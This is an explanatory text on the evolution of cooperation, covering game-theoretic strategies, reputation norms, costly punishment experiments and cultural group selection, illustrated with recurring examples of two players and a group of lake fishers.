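
If Rose and Bill both play tit-for-tat, one accidental defection makes them take turns exploiting each other until another error occurs. That error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common and each player averages 1.5, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. If the game goes on long enough, even very rare errors destroy half of what the players gain from cooperation.

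Generous tit-for-tat ends such feuds by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects. Nowak gives the probability of forgiveness as 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. In the standard game, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, so the probability is one half and an accidental defection sets off only one retaliation on average.

More forgiveness than this would encourage exploitation. A player who defects once gains 1 in that round. If the partner forgives with probability q, the defector loses the partner's cooperation in the next round with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is 2(1 − q). Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as q is at most one half. That limit applies to games that never end. If a game lasts five rounds on average, the next round may not happen, so q can be at most three eighths.

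Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, whose success Nowak and Sigmund first reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). In the standard game, a player repeats the last move after earning 2 or 3 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. If Bill defects by accident, he earns 3 and defects again, while Rose earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, since a player who defects against one by accident earns 3 and keeps defecting.

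Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against constant defectors because it keeps offering them cooperation. In the standard game, a defector earns 3 and 1 in alternate rounds against it. That averages 2 per round, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift players earns when they play each other. According to Nowak and Sigmund, the strategy resists constant defectors in an endless game if b is more than twice c. In the standard game, b is exactly twice c, and if the game is expected to last five rounds, the defector earns 10.6 on average, compared with 10 for each of the two win-stay, lose-shift players. For smaller benefits, Nowak and Sigmund found success with a variant that only sometimes returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

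### Why no simple strategy is stable for ever

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, selection removes any rare alternative. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no deterministic strategy has this property in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players are likely enough to meet again. Their argument relies on alternatives that behave exactly like the common strategy until a third strategy appears.

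Tit-for-two-tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith entered in Axelrod's second tournament, retaliates only after two defections in a row. In a population of tit-for-tat players it always cooperates, earns the same as everyone else and can become more common by chance. Suppose a few players then use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat earns about 6.7 over an expected five rounds. Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating after the opening defection and earns 8, so it spreads at the expense of tit-for-tat. Errors complicate this argument because they create differences between strategies that would otherwise behave identically, and selection can then favor one over another.

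Unconditional cooperators can spread through a tit-for-tat population in the same way. A defector earns 7 against tit-for-tat and 15 against an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 10. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than three eighths of the population, defectors can invade.

Nowak and Sigmund saw cooperation rise and collapse repeatedly in simulations where players sometimes made mistakes. Constant defectors took over from a random starting mixture, and then a small cluster of players close to tit-for-tat displaced them. Generous tit-for-tat soon replaced those players, but unconditional cooperators gradually replaced generous tit-for-tat, which allowed defectors to spread again. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed a wider range of strategies, win-stay, lose-shift often interrupted the cycle for a long time.

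### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple strategy can force an opponent to accept an unfair share, which researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. Their "zero-determinant" strategies depend only on the previous round, yet they fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does.

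Suppose Rose wants her gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 to be three times Bill's. In the standard game she can achieve this by cooperating with probability 5/7 after Bill cooperates and never cooperating after he defects. If Bill always defects, both earn 1. If he always cooperates, he earns 10/7, or about 1.43, and she earns 16/7, or about 2.29. Her gain of 9/7 is then three times his gain of 3/7, and the ratio is the same if he cooperates only some of the time. Bill maximises his payoff by cooperating in every round, although most of the gain goes to Rose.

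An opponent who only adjusts towards higher payoffs will therefore give in. One who realises that Rose can change her strategy may hold out for better terms, even though this lowers both players' payoffs. But holding out is useless if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention. So besides being good at maximising his payoff, Bill must judge whether his resistance can influence her.

People do give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

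As extortioners spread through a population, they meet each other more often, and each earns only 1 when they do. Two reciprocators earn 2 each, and they lose nothing in the long run by refusing to be exploited. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners could help a population escape from constant defection but didn't remain common, except in populations of about ten or fewer. In such small groups, doing better than one's opponent matters more than earning a high total. Extortioners could try to recognise and spare each other, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that their opponents would soon evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

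Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified generous zero-determinant strategies that thrive under natural selection. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who does the same and, if cooperation breaks down, accepts a greater loss than the partner. In a large population where selection is weak, no mutant has an advantage over generous players as long as a generous player's loss is less than about twice the partner's. In the standard game, a player who always returns cooperation can forgive up to about one defection in five and stay within this limit. When Stewart and Plotkin let populations evolve among all strategies that depend only on the previous round, the populations spent over 100 times as long near these generous strategies as chance would predict, unless they were very small.

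Extortion can last if the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living in them, and let the microbes evolve faster. The microbes adapted to their hosts' behavior, so the hosts benefited from demanding a larger share. In one simulation, the hosts got more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

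Larger groups also favour exploitation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021), generous players resisted invasion in games of two, three and five players but not ten. But exploiters can sometimes help sustain cooperation. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated players who match others' contributions up to about half and then cut back. When the common good required a minimum level of contributions, groups of twelve settled at about 56% partial exploiters and 23% unconditional cooperators. Without the partial exploiters, constant defectors took over groups of nine or more. Even one unconditional cooperator among partial exploiters can lift contributions past the minimum, which makes cooperating worthwhile.

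### Assortment

Cooperation can also spread without memory or retaliation if cooperators meet each other often enough. Suppose everyone plays once, has a fraction r of their encounters with players of their own type, and meets the rest of the population at random otherwise. A cooperator then pays c but receives b more often than a defector does, by exactly r. The difference between their payoffs is rb − c, so cooperators spread if

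r > c/b.

In the standard game, r must be above one half for cooperation to spread. Over five rounds, tit-for-tat players needed an r of only one sixth to start spreading, because they stop helping a defector after the first round.

When the assortment comes from shared ancestry, this is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. A gene for helping relatives spreads if the benefit multiplied by the relatedness r exceeds the cost. Here r is the probability of sharing a gene by descent, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. J. B. S. Haldane supposedly said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the benefit multiplied by r equals the cost of his own life.

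Cooperators also meet each other unusually often when they form clusters, which happens if offspring stay near their parents or people copy their neighbours. In the model Nowak uses, each individual has k neighbours. When a random individual dies, each neighbour's chance of filling the vacancy is proportional to its payoff. Cooperation can then spread if b/c is greater than k, at least when selection is weak and the population is much larger than k.

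Competition between groups produces assortment too. Two large groups of equal size might play the standard game internally, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%. If offspring are proportional to payoffs, the share of cooperators falls in both groups, to about 85% and 2%. Yet the more cooperative group grows so much faster that cooperators rise from 50% to 55% of the whole population. Cooperators meet other cooperators 82% of the time, while defectors meet cooperators 18% of the time, so r is 0.64, above the required one half. Defectors continue to spread within each group, so the gain lasts only if some process keeps producing groups made up mostly of cooperators.

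### Nowak's five rules

Nowak combined these results and those for reciprocity into five rules. In the fifth mechanism, indirect reciprocity, individuals help those known to have helped others. In the table, b is 2 and c is 1.

| Mechanism | Rule | Requirement in the standard game |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatedness > c/b | Closer relatives than full siblings |
| Direct reciprocity | Chance of another round > c/b | Above one half |
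| Indirect reciprocity | Chance of knowing a player's reputation > c/b | Above one half |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > number of neighbours | Fewer than two neighbours on average |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | More groups than members per group |

Meeting the requirement for kin, network or group selection gives cooperators an advantage whether they are rare or common, but meeting it for either form of reciprocity only means that established cooperators can keep defectors out. A single tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant only if the chance of another round is above three quarters.

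The five mechanisms also overlap. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths’*, found that direct and indirect reciprocity change the payoffs in exactly the same way and counted four mechanisms instead of five. In the supplement to his article, Nowak shows that his group selection model has the same form as assortment among relatives, with r equal to m/(m + n).

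### The dispute over group selection

In the group selection model, only individuals reproduce. Groups that grow to their maximum size sometimes split, and each time one does, another group dies out. Cooperative groups grow and split faster, but defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside any mixed group. Migration between groups makes it harder for cooperation to survive. If each group accepts z migrants on average during its lifetime, b/c must exceed 1 + z + n/m. With twenty groups of ten, cooperation in the standard game survives only if z is below one half.

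Biologists have argued about group selection since the 1960s, when Vero Wynne-Edwards explained a wide range of animal behaviour as serving the good of the group. George Williams severely criticised this explanation in 1966, and most of the field rejected group selection for decades. Nowak and Sigmund defend it as a powerful mechanism where there are many small groups and little migration between them. They cite a 2005 study that attributes much of the cooperation among social insects to group selection rather than kinship.

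Critics reply that groups in nature seldom stay separate enough, and that when they do, their members are usually relatives, so Hamilton's rule already explains the cooperation. In 2010, Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson renewed the argument in *Nature* by questioning the value of kin selection theory. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply defending the theory.

Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same process. When the two approaches give the same condition for cooperation to evolve, as in Nowak's model, observing that it evolved is not evidence for one over the other. How often real populations have enough small, separate groups is a factual question, and the answer may differ between animals and people. Human migrants can adopt the customs of the group they join, so cultural differences between groups can survive levels of migration that would soon erase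 genetic differences.

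## Reputation and punishment among strangers

Rose and Bill could sustain cooperation because each expected to meet the other again. Strangers who meet only once have no later round in which to answer a defection. In large groups, retaliation is hard to direct at the offender alone. The fishers on the lake can answer an overfisher by taking more themselves, but this also hurts everyone who held back. People deal with both problems by keeping track of how others behave and by giving up something of their own to punish particular offenders.

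### Image scoring

Models of reputation usually break the standard game into single acts of help. One player, the donor, can give up 1 point so that another, the recipient, gains 2. In indirect reciprocity the recipient never returns the favour, and the donor's reward comes from third parties.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a hundred players who each started with an image score of zero. Helping someone raised a player's score by 1, and refusing lowered it by 1. Each player inherited a threshold and helped anyone whose score reached it, so players with very low thresholds helped everybody and those with very high ones helped nobody. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by a tenth of what the recipient gained. Players had 2.5 interactions on average, almost never with the same partner twice,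 and left offspring in proportion to their total payoffs. The population started with a random mixture of thresholds, but after 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero and so helped anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

Reputation sustains cooperation only if players check the recipient's record. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered only their own score, cooperation fell below 0.1%, because a good score brings no benefit if nobody checks it. In two other simulations, players considered both their own score and the recipient's. When everyone saw every act, players with the most common strategy stopped helping once their own score reached 1, and players overall helped in 55% of interactions. When only some players saw each act, those with the most common strategy stopped at 4, and the overall rate was 57%.

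A simpler model shows how widely records must be known. Say that a player has a good image after helping and a bad one after refusing, and that everyone else helps players with a good image and gives unknown players the benefit of the doubt. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. If Rose refuses to help, she saves 1 and has a bad image until she is next a donor. In a long game she will be a recipient once, on average, before that happens. If the donor she meets knows her record with probability q, she can expect to lose 2q. Helping therefore pays if q is above one half or, with other payoffs, if

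q > c/b,

which is the rule that Nowak later listed for indirect reciprocity. In shorter games she may not be a recipient again before the end, so the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the standard payoffs, that is three rounds if everyone knows every record and five if q is three quarters.

Records are harder to know in large populations. In another set of simulations, where an average of ten players saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

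### Judging why someone refused

Image scoring gives players no incentive to punish defectors. Suppose Bill has refused to help others and now needs help from Rose. If she refuses him, her image suffers as much as if she had refused a generous person. By the same arithmetic, she saves 1 and can expect to lose 2q, so whenever records are known well enough to make helping worthwhile, she loses more by refusing him than she saves. More careful reasoning therefore makes cooperation less stable here, because players who worked this out would help everyone and defectors would go unpunished.

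Selection produces a similar result more slowly, because unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among discriminators, as they do among tit-for-tat players. If payoffs are standard, there are five rounds on average and records are fully known, defectors can return once discriminators make up less than three quarters of the population. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their simulations, they saw endless cycles like those in the repeated game.

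Observers can fix this by considering whom Rose refused. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* distinguishes first-order information, about what a player did, from second-order information, about the person they did it to. Nearly everyone who studies these rules agrees that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ in how they judge behaviour towards a bad person.

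| Rule | Refusing a bad person is | Helping a bad person is |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Staying | ignored | ignored |

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed the last of these rules in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under this rule, a donor's image doesn't change when they meet a bad person.

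Under simple standing or stern judging, Rose can refuse Bill, save 1 and remain in good standing. Her refusal no longer requires any sacrifice, so Bill has good reason to expect it. Under stern judging, helping him would even damage her reputation.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every rule of this kind that can sustain cooperation. If a judgement can depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and what the donor did, there are eight situations to judge and 256 ways to judge them. There are also 16 ways to decide whom to help, given one's own reputation and the recipient's. Among the 4,096 combinations, Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that sustain cooperation, now called the "leading eight". According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, these lead to full cooperation as errors become rare, and any player who departs from them does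 worse.

Under all eight rules, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. A good person can refuse a bad one and stay good, and a bad person can regain a good reputation by helping a good one. The rules differ in three cases: a good person helps a bad one, a bad person helps another bad one, and a bad person refuses another bad one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, under which a good person who refuses a bad one gets a bad reputation.

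### When people disagree about reputations

These results assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. To judge Rose for refusing Bill, an observer must know Bill's reputation, which depends on whom Bill refused and what that person had done before. If observers form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes, Rose may think her refusal is justified while someone else thinks it is spiteful.

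Stern judging works badly when observers disagree. An observer approves of Rose for helping Bill if the observer thinks well of him, and for refusing him if not. Two observers who disagree about Bill will therefore disagree about Rose, and then about anyone who helps or refuses her. These disagreements never die out, and new mistakes add to them. If everyone observes every act and misjudges 1% of them, two people agree about a third person only 75% of the time once everyone has been judged 17 times. Eventually they agree half the time, which is no better than chance. Someone who always defects then receives as much help as anyone else without giving any.

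Simple standing does much better under the same conditions, because an observer who thinks badly of Bill approves of Rose whether she helps him or not. About 98% of opinions remain favourable, and a constant defector gets help only 3% of the time. But unconditional cooperators can still spread by chance. Compared with followers of the norm, they get help 99% of the time instead of 98%, but they also give it every time they are asked instead of 98% of the time. With the standard payoffs, these differences almost exactly cancel. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) therefore tests each of the leading eight against both unconditional cooperators and defectors when opinions are private and unreliable.

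People can restore agreement by talking. If each person in the stern-judging example took a fifth of their opinions from a common source, such as a well-informed gossip, agreement would settle at 76% instead of 50%. If they took half, it would settle at 95%. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) shows more generally that the stability of cooperation depends on how strongly people's opinions are correlated, and that no cooperative rule is stable if their opinions are independent. But a common source also spreads its mistakes and lies to everyone who trusts it.

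Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, showed that people can agree on someone's reputation without gossip or a trusted institution if each looks at several of that person's acts and tolerates some bad ones. They summarise the method as "look twice, forgive once". If any single act has a 5% chance of giving the wrong impression, an observer who judges by one act will condemn 5% of reliable helpers, while one who looks at two acts and condemns only if both seem bad will condemn 0.25%. However, the more forgiving rule also lets almost 10% of constant defectors pass, up from 5%.

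In the model, this tolerant use of several observations evolved by itself, but individuals usually did not use all the information they could get. In a news release about the work, Moser quotes one of the researchers calling information "a double-edged sword". *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* makes the related proposal of keeping scores on a finer scale than good and bad, so that a single mistaken judgement need not turn a good reputation into a bad one.

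### Why contributions to public goods decline

Refusing to help someone affects only that person, but withholding a contribution to a public good also hurts the other contributors, who may then withhold theirs.

People who play public goods games repeatedly tend to contribute generously at first and little or nothing by the end. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions started at 40% to 60% of what players had. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

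Most of these people do not set out to exploit the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that classifies 61% of players as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others give, and only 19% as free riders. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to conditional cooperators, many of whom want to give somewhat less than the others do. If everyone gave 80% of the previous round's average, contributions that began at 10 tokens each would fall to 1.3 by the tenth round, even with no pure free riders in the group.

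This explanation leaves out much individual behaviour. In 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people, Hausladen and colleagues found that 21% of the players often switched between cooperating and defecting. The team suggests that because these players frequently return to cooperating, a patient group can avoid an unnecessary breakdown. Some researchers think that players contribute partly because they misunderstand the game, but how much confusion matters is still disputed.

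### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish free riders at their own expense, and whether this would stop the decline. They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could contribute any number to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every group member, or 1.6 in total. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. If three contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the fourth ended with 44.

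Every student played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version in which they saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's income for the round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points for the same person cost 30. Some groups stayed together throughout, while other students joined a new random group in every round.

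Nobody could build a personal reputation, even in the groups that stayed together, because the screen listed the other members in a different order each time. The students also knew when the game would end. If all of them had cared only about money, and had known this about each other, nobody would have punished or contributed.

| | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round | Contributed nothing in the last round |
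|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 | 75% |
| New groups, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 | 8% |
| Same group, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 | 53% |
| Same group, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 | 0% |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, so students evidently expected others to punish low contributors. In the groups that stayed together, students did so. Someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of that round's income.

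A small chance of meeting again cannot explain the result. In another experiment, with 48 students, Fehr and Gächter arranged the groups so that nobody met anyone twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the randomly mixed groups. They ran a similar experiment for a 2002 article in *Nature*, with six rounds with punishment, six without, and no repeated meetings. Contributions again rose with punishment and fell without it.

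The severity of punishment helps to explain why the stable groups reached almost full cooperation while the changing groups did not. Before any punishment, a member gains 0.6 tokens by withholding a token. In stable groups, each token below the others' average drew about 0.42 more punishment points. At typical incomes this cost a free rider about 1.3 tokens, so contributing more was clearly profitable. In changing groups the loss was about 0.65 tokens, barely more than the gain from withholding.

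The students carried out threats like Rose's vow to pay 1 to destroy 2 of Bill's winnings, which a selfish Rose would not keep. Fehr and Gächter think anger was the reason. They asked other students to imagine meeting a person who had contributed 2 tokens while the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but only 4 if the others had given between 3 and 7.

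Anger at free riding may not be the only reason people punish. Sigmund's *Punish or perish* describes an experiment in which a lottery decided the players' incomes. Many players paid to reduce the incomes of the highest earners, who had done nothing wrong. In another experiment, punishers lost as much money as they took from free riders, so punishing could not narrow the income gap between them. Contributors still punished vigorously, which a dislike of inequality cannot easily explain.

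Cooperation in these groups depended on how well people reasoned and also on their goals, which included seeing free riders punished. That goal is not irrational, but a perfect reasoner need not share it. Four perfect reasoners who wanted only money would each have ended every round with 20 tokens.

### When punishment costs more than it saves

Higher contributions don't always mean higher incomes, because punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. With punishment, the stable groups were ahead from the fourth round onwards and finished about 20% ahead. The changing groups finished about 10% ahead, but they needed nine rounds to overtake the groups that couldn't punish, so a five-round experiment would have shown that punishment made strangers poorer.

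An example shows why punishment takes so long to benefit the group. Suppose three members contribute 17 tokens each and the fourth contributes none, which leaves the free rider with 40.4 tokens. Punishing the free rider with 6.8 points removes 27.5 of those tokens and costs the punishers at least 6.8, so the group loses at least 34. If the free rider then contributes 17 tokens per round, the group gains 10.2 tokens each round and recovers its loss in the fourth. If the free rider leaves right after the punishment, the group recovers nothing.

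Of those punished for contributing less than everything, 89% in stable groups and 78% in changing groups gave more in the next round. But in the changing groups, the benefit went to people other than the punishers.

This difference matters for whether punishment is altruistic. A punished student in a stable group raised their contribution by 4.6 tokens on average, which returned 1.8 tokens to each member in the next round. If a single punishment point produced that increase, the punisher got back more than the one token it cost. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) argues that much of the experimental evidence comes from situations like this, where punishers can expect to profit. Selfish players could then have a reason to punish, at least until the last few rounds. That reason doesn't apply to students who would never meet the free rider again.

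Punishment is more worthwhile in longer games. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports an experiment by Gächter in which some groups played for fifty rounds. Even in their first ten rounds, these groups contributed more, punished less severely and earned more than groups that knew they would stop after ten. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players could cheat or punish without consequences.

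Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl found that the effect of punishment depends heavily on how much it costs relative to the damage it does, as summarised in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff outperforms previous*. The effect also depends on who is punished. Free riders sometimes punish contributors, perhaps in revenge, and they do so far more in some societies than in others.

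Even effective punishment can leave people worse off if it enforces a harmful rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of norms of sexual purity, which people in some cultures enforce by punishing offenders. The threat of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, much as the folk theorem allows almost any division of the gains between two patient players.

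### Who punishes those who don't punish?

Punishment solves one free-rider problem but creates another. If fear of punishment keeps everyone cooperating, each person benefits whether or not they help punish. Someone who cooperates but leaves punishment to others is called a second-order free rider.

On the lake, overfishing raised one fisher's two-month catch from 20 tons to 26 and reduced each of the other four fishers' catches by 4 tons. If each of these four gives up 0.75 tons to take 2.25 tons from the offender, the offender loses 9 tons and ends up with 17, less than the 20 tons he would have caught without overfishing.

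| Number who punish | Fine | Offender's total | Does overfishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 17 | No |
| 3 | 6.75 | 19.25 | No |
| 2 | 4.5 | 21.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 26 | Yes |

One of the four can stop punishing and the threat will still deter overfishing. That fisher will be 0.75 tons better off than the other three whenever somebody overfishes. As long as nobody does, punishers and non-punishers catch the same amount, so the number of non-punishers can grow by chance. When only two punishers are left, overfishing becomes profitable again.

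Sigmund points out that punishers also have trouble becoming established when they are rare. Punishing four overfishers would reduce a lone restrained fisher's total from 14 tons to 11, but would reduce each overfisher's total by only 2.25 tons. A population can therefore remain without punishers even though it would do better with them.

Non-punishers could be punished as well, but that is also a burden, so some people would leave it to others and become third-order free riders, and so on. Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence that people punish non-punishers. A tendency to copy the majority could protect punishment once it is common, but would make it even harder to establish.

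The fishers could instead pay for sanctions in advance by hiring a warden. When fishers do their own punishing and nobody overfishes, no one can tell who would have punished. But a warden can see who hasn't paid before the season begins, and fine them. The drawback is that everyone must pay even in years when nobody breaks the rules. In an experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues, most people chose a common fund of this kind if it also punished second-order free riders.

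Punishers can also make their threat conditional on each other. Suppose each fisher promises to punish overfishing only if at least two others will join in. A lone willing fisher would then never have to punish anyone. If exactly three fishers are willing, each knows that dropping out would end the threat. Dropping out would save a fisher 0.75 tons but lose that fisher 4 tons to overfishing, so a purely selfish fisher would keep the promise as long as the others could see whether it was sincere. A fourth volunteer would not have this reason to stay, because the threat would hold with three. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* also lists coordination among punishers as one of the conditions that make punishment likely to benefit the group.

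Sigmund explains how punishers can be helped to become established in models of optional participation, where people may stay out of the joint project and accept a modest but certain income. When defectors are common, the project yields less than staying out, so most people leave and the defectors have few people left to exploit. A few cooperators who then find each other do better than those who stayed out. Punishers among them have hardly anyone to punish, so they lose little by punishing while they spread. Second-order free riders can still let defectors back in, but in these models this happens rarely and does not last long. The result requires that people can leave, so it does not apply to a commons on which everyone depends.

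People given a choice between groups seem to learn the value of sanctions. In an experiment Sigmund describes, players chose before each round whether to play with or without punishment. Many chose the version without punishment at first, but after a few rounds they switched to the version that allowed it.

In *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied punishers who take back some of what defectors have taken from them. These punishers have a selfish reason to punish, but only if the rules let them keep what they take. In the experiments above, nobody received the fines.

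Refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is a cheaper sanction than a fine, because the refuser saves money. In an experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski, players alternated between a public goods game and rounds in which they could help each other individually. They could refuse to help anyone who had contributed too little in the public goods game. Such a refusal need not harm the refuser's reputation if others judge by the rules of the leading eight. Sigmund reports that players who could both refuse help and impose fines used fewer fines, aimed them more accurately at free riders and contributed more than players who could only impose fines.

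Sigmund argues that outside the laboratory, people seldom make sacrifices to punish each other directly. Villagers find it easier to gossip behind a bully's back than to confront him, and if someone's reputation gets bad enough, everyone may refuse to deal with them. Large societies leave most punishment to courts and police, who also restrain people from taking revenge themselves.

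## Culture: norms, institutions and the rules of shared resources

The fishers on the lake could enforce a limit of 10 tons by fining whoever exceeds it, and they could enforce a pointless rule the same way. Suppose custom requires each of them to burn a ton of fish every month as an offering, and the other four together impose a 9-ton fine on anyone who refuses. A fisher loses 1 ton by obeying and 9 by refusing, so all five obey, although together they burn 60 tons a year. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the theory of cultural evolution, argued that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, useful or destructive, if being punished is worse than complying. In their model people also punish those who fail to punish, so second-order free riders gain nothing.

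Repetition and reputation can sustain many outcomes, so two patient players can settle on mutual cooperation, a lopsided bargain or permanent defection. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) calls this the equilibrium selection problem and lists three processes that might solve it. Powerful people may push for the norms that suit them, shocks such as epidemics and floods may weed out fragile norms, or groups with different norms may compete. Of these, only competition between groups systematically favours norms that benefit the whole group.

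### How good norms might spread

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of each other and enforce, if only by disapproval. Institutions are sets of norms that govern some part of life, such as marriage or fishing rights. Joseph Henrich and others propose that humans evolved a "norm psychology", a readiness to look for local rules, adopt them and object when others break them.

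Experiments with children support part of this. In one that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, 833 children and 255 adults in eight populations, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to residents of Berlin, chose either to take two rewards for themselves or to take one and give one to an anonymous partner. Beforehand, they watched an adult from their own community call the equal split good, call the selfish choice good, or accept both. In every population, children moved towards whatever the adult had endorsed. As they grew older, their choices also became more like those of the adults around them.

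People also copy the successful, the prestigious and the majority. Copying the majority can preserve differences between groups that would otherwise disappear. Suppose everyone in a village follows a cooperative norm, but in each generation newcomers without the norm replace 10% of the villagers. If children inherited the norm as they inherit genes, and nothing else favoured it, only 35% of the village would follow it after ten generations. If each child instead looks at three random villagers and does what most of them do, the share who follow the norm settles at about 93%.

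Such differences affect how well groups compete with one another. A village that doesn't burn fish has more to eat than one that does, so it may raise more children, attract migrants, survive a bad year or win a war. Its neighbours may also copy its customs, as many countries copied parts of the American constitution. The theory of cultural group selection holds that these processes spread cooperative norms.

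Henrich and Muthukrishna give a condition for competition between groups to sustain cooperation. If cooperating costs c and gives others b, it must be true that

Rb > c, where R = F/(1 − F).

F is the fraction of the variation in a norm that lies between groups rather than within them. With the standard game's costs and benefits, F must exceed one third.

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) measured F among four herding peoples in northern Kenya, using 49 norms. F was between 0.09 and 0.22 for pairs of ethnic groups and below 0.06 for pairs of clans. For genes, the largest value in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Congo was 0.002, at which b would have to be 499 times c. At the highest Kenyan value, b would have to be about 3.7 times c, which is still more than in the standard game.

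The Kenyan differences would therefore be too small to spread a self-sacrificing norm in the standard game. They could be large enough if sanctions already made obedience worthwhile within each group, because competition between groups would then only have to favour better norms over worse ones. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) separates these two versions of the theory. Conformity leads people to act against their own interests in the older version, whereas punishment makes cooperation self-interested in the newer one, so people need not be altruists.

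Handley and Mathew also asked 759 herders about 16 everyday situations, such as sharing water or finding a stranger's animals unguarded. The more two groups' norms differed, the less willing their members were to cooperate with each other. The predicted chance that a herder would endorse cooperating was nearly halved at an F of 0.15 compared with 0.05. This is what the theory predicts, but cultural difference and geographic distance were correlated at 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding, which were less closely tied to distance, predicted cooperation best. The herders were also giving opinions about stories, and they may behave differently when their own cattle are at stake.

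### Is competition between groups necessary?

Smith finds little evidence that people conform blindly when cooperation is costly. In experiments, people tend to copy whoever earns most, who in a mixed group is usually a free rider. People also break norms they profess. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters, who have better marriage prospects. Conquest would probably take at least 500 years to spread a cultural trait widely, but some communities have replaced a bad rule with a better one within a decade, without a rival group to copy or fight.

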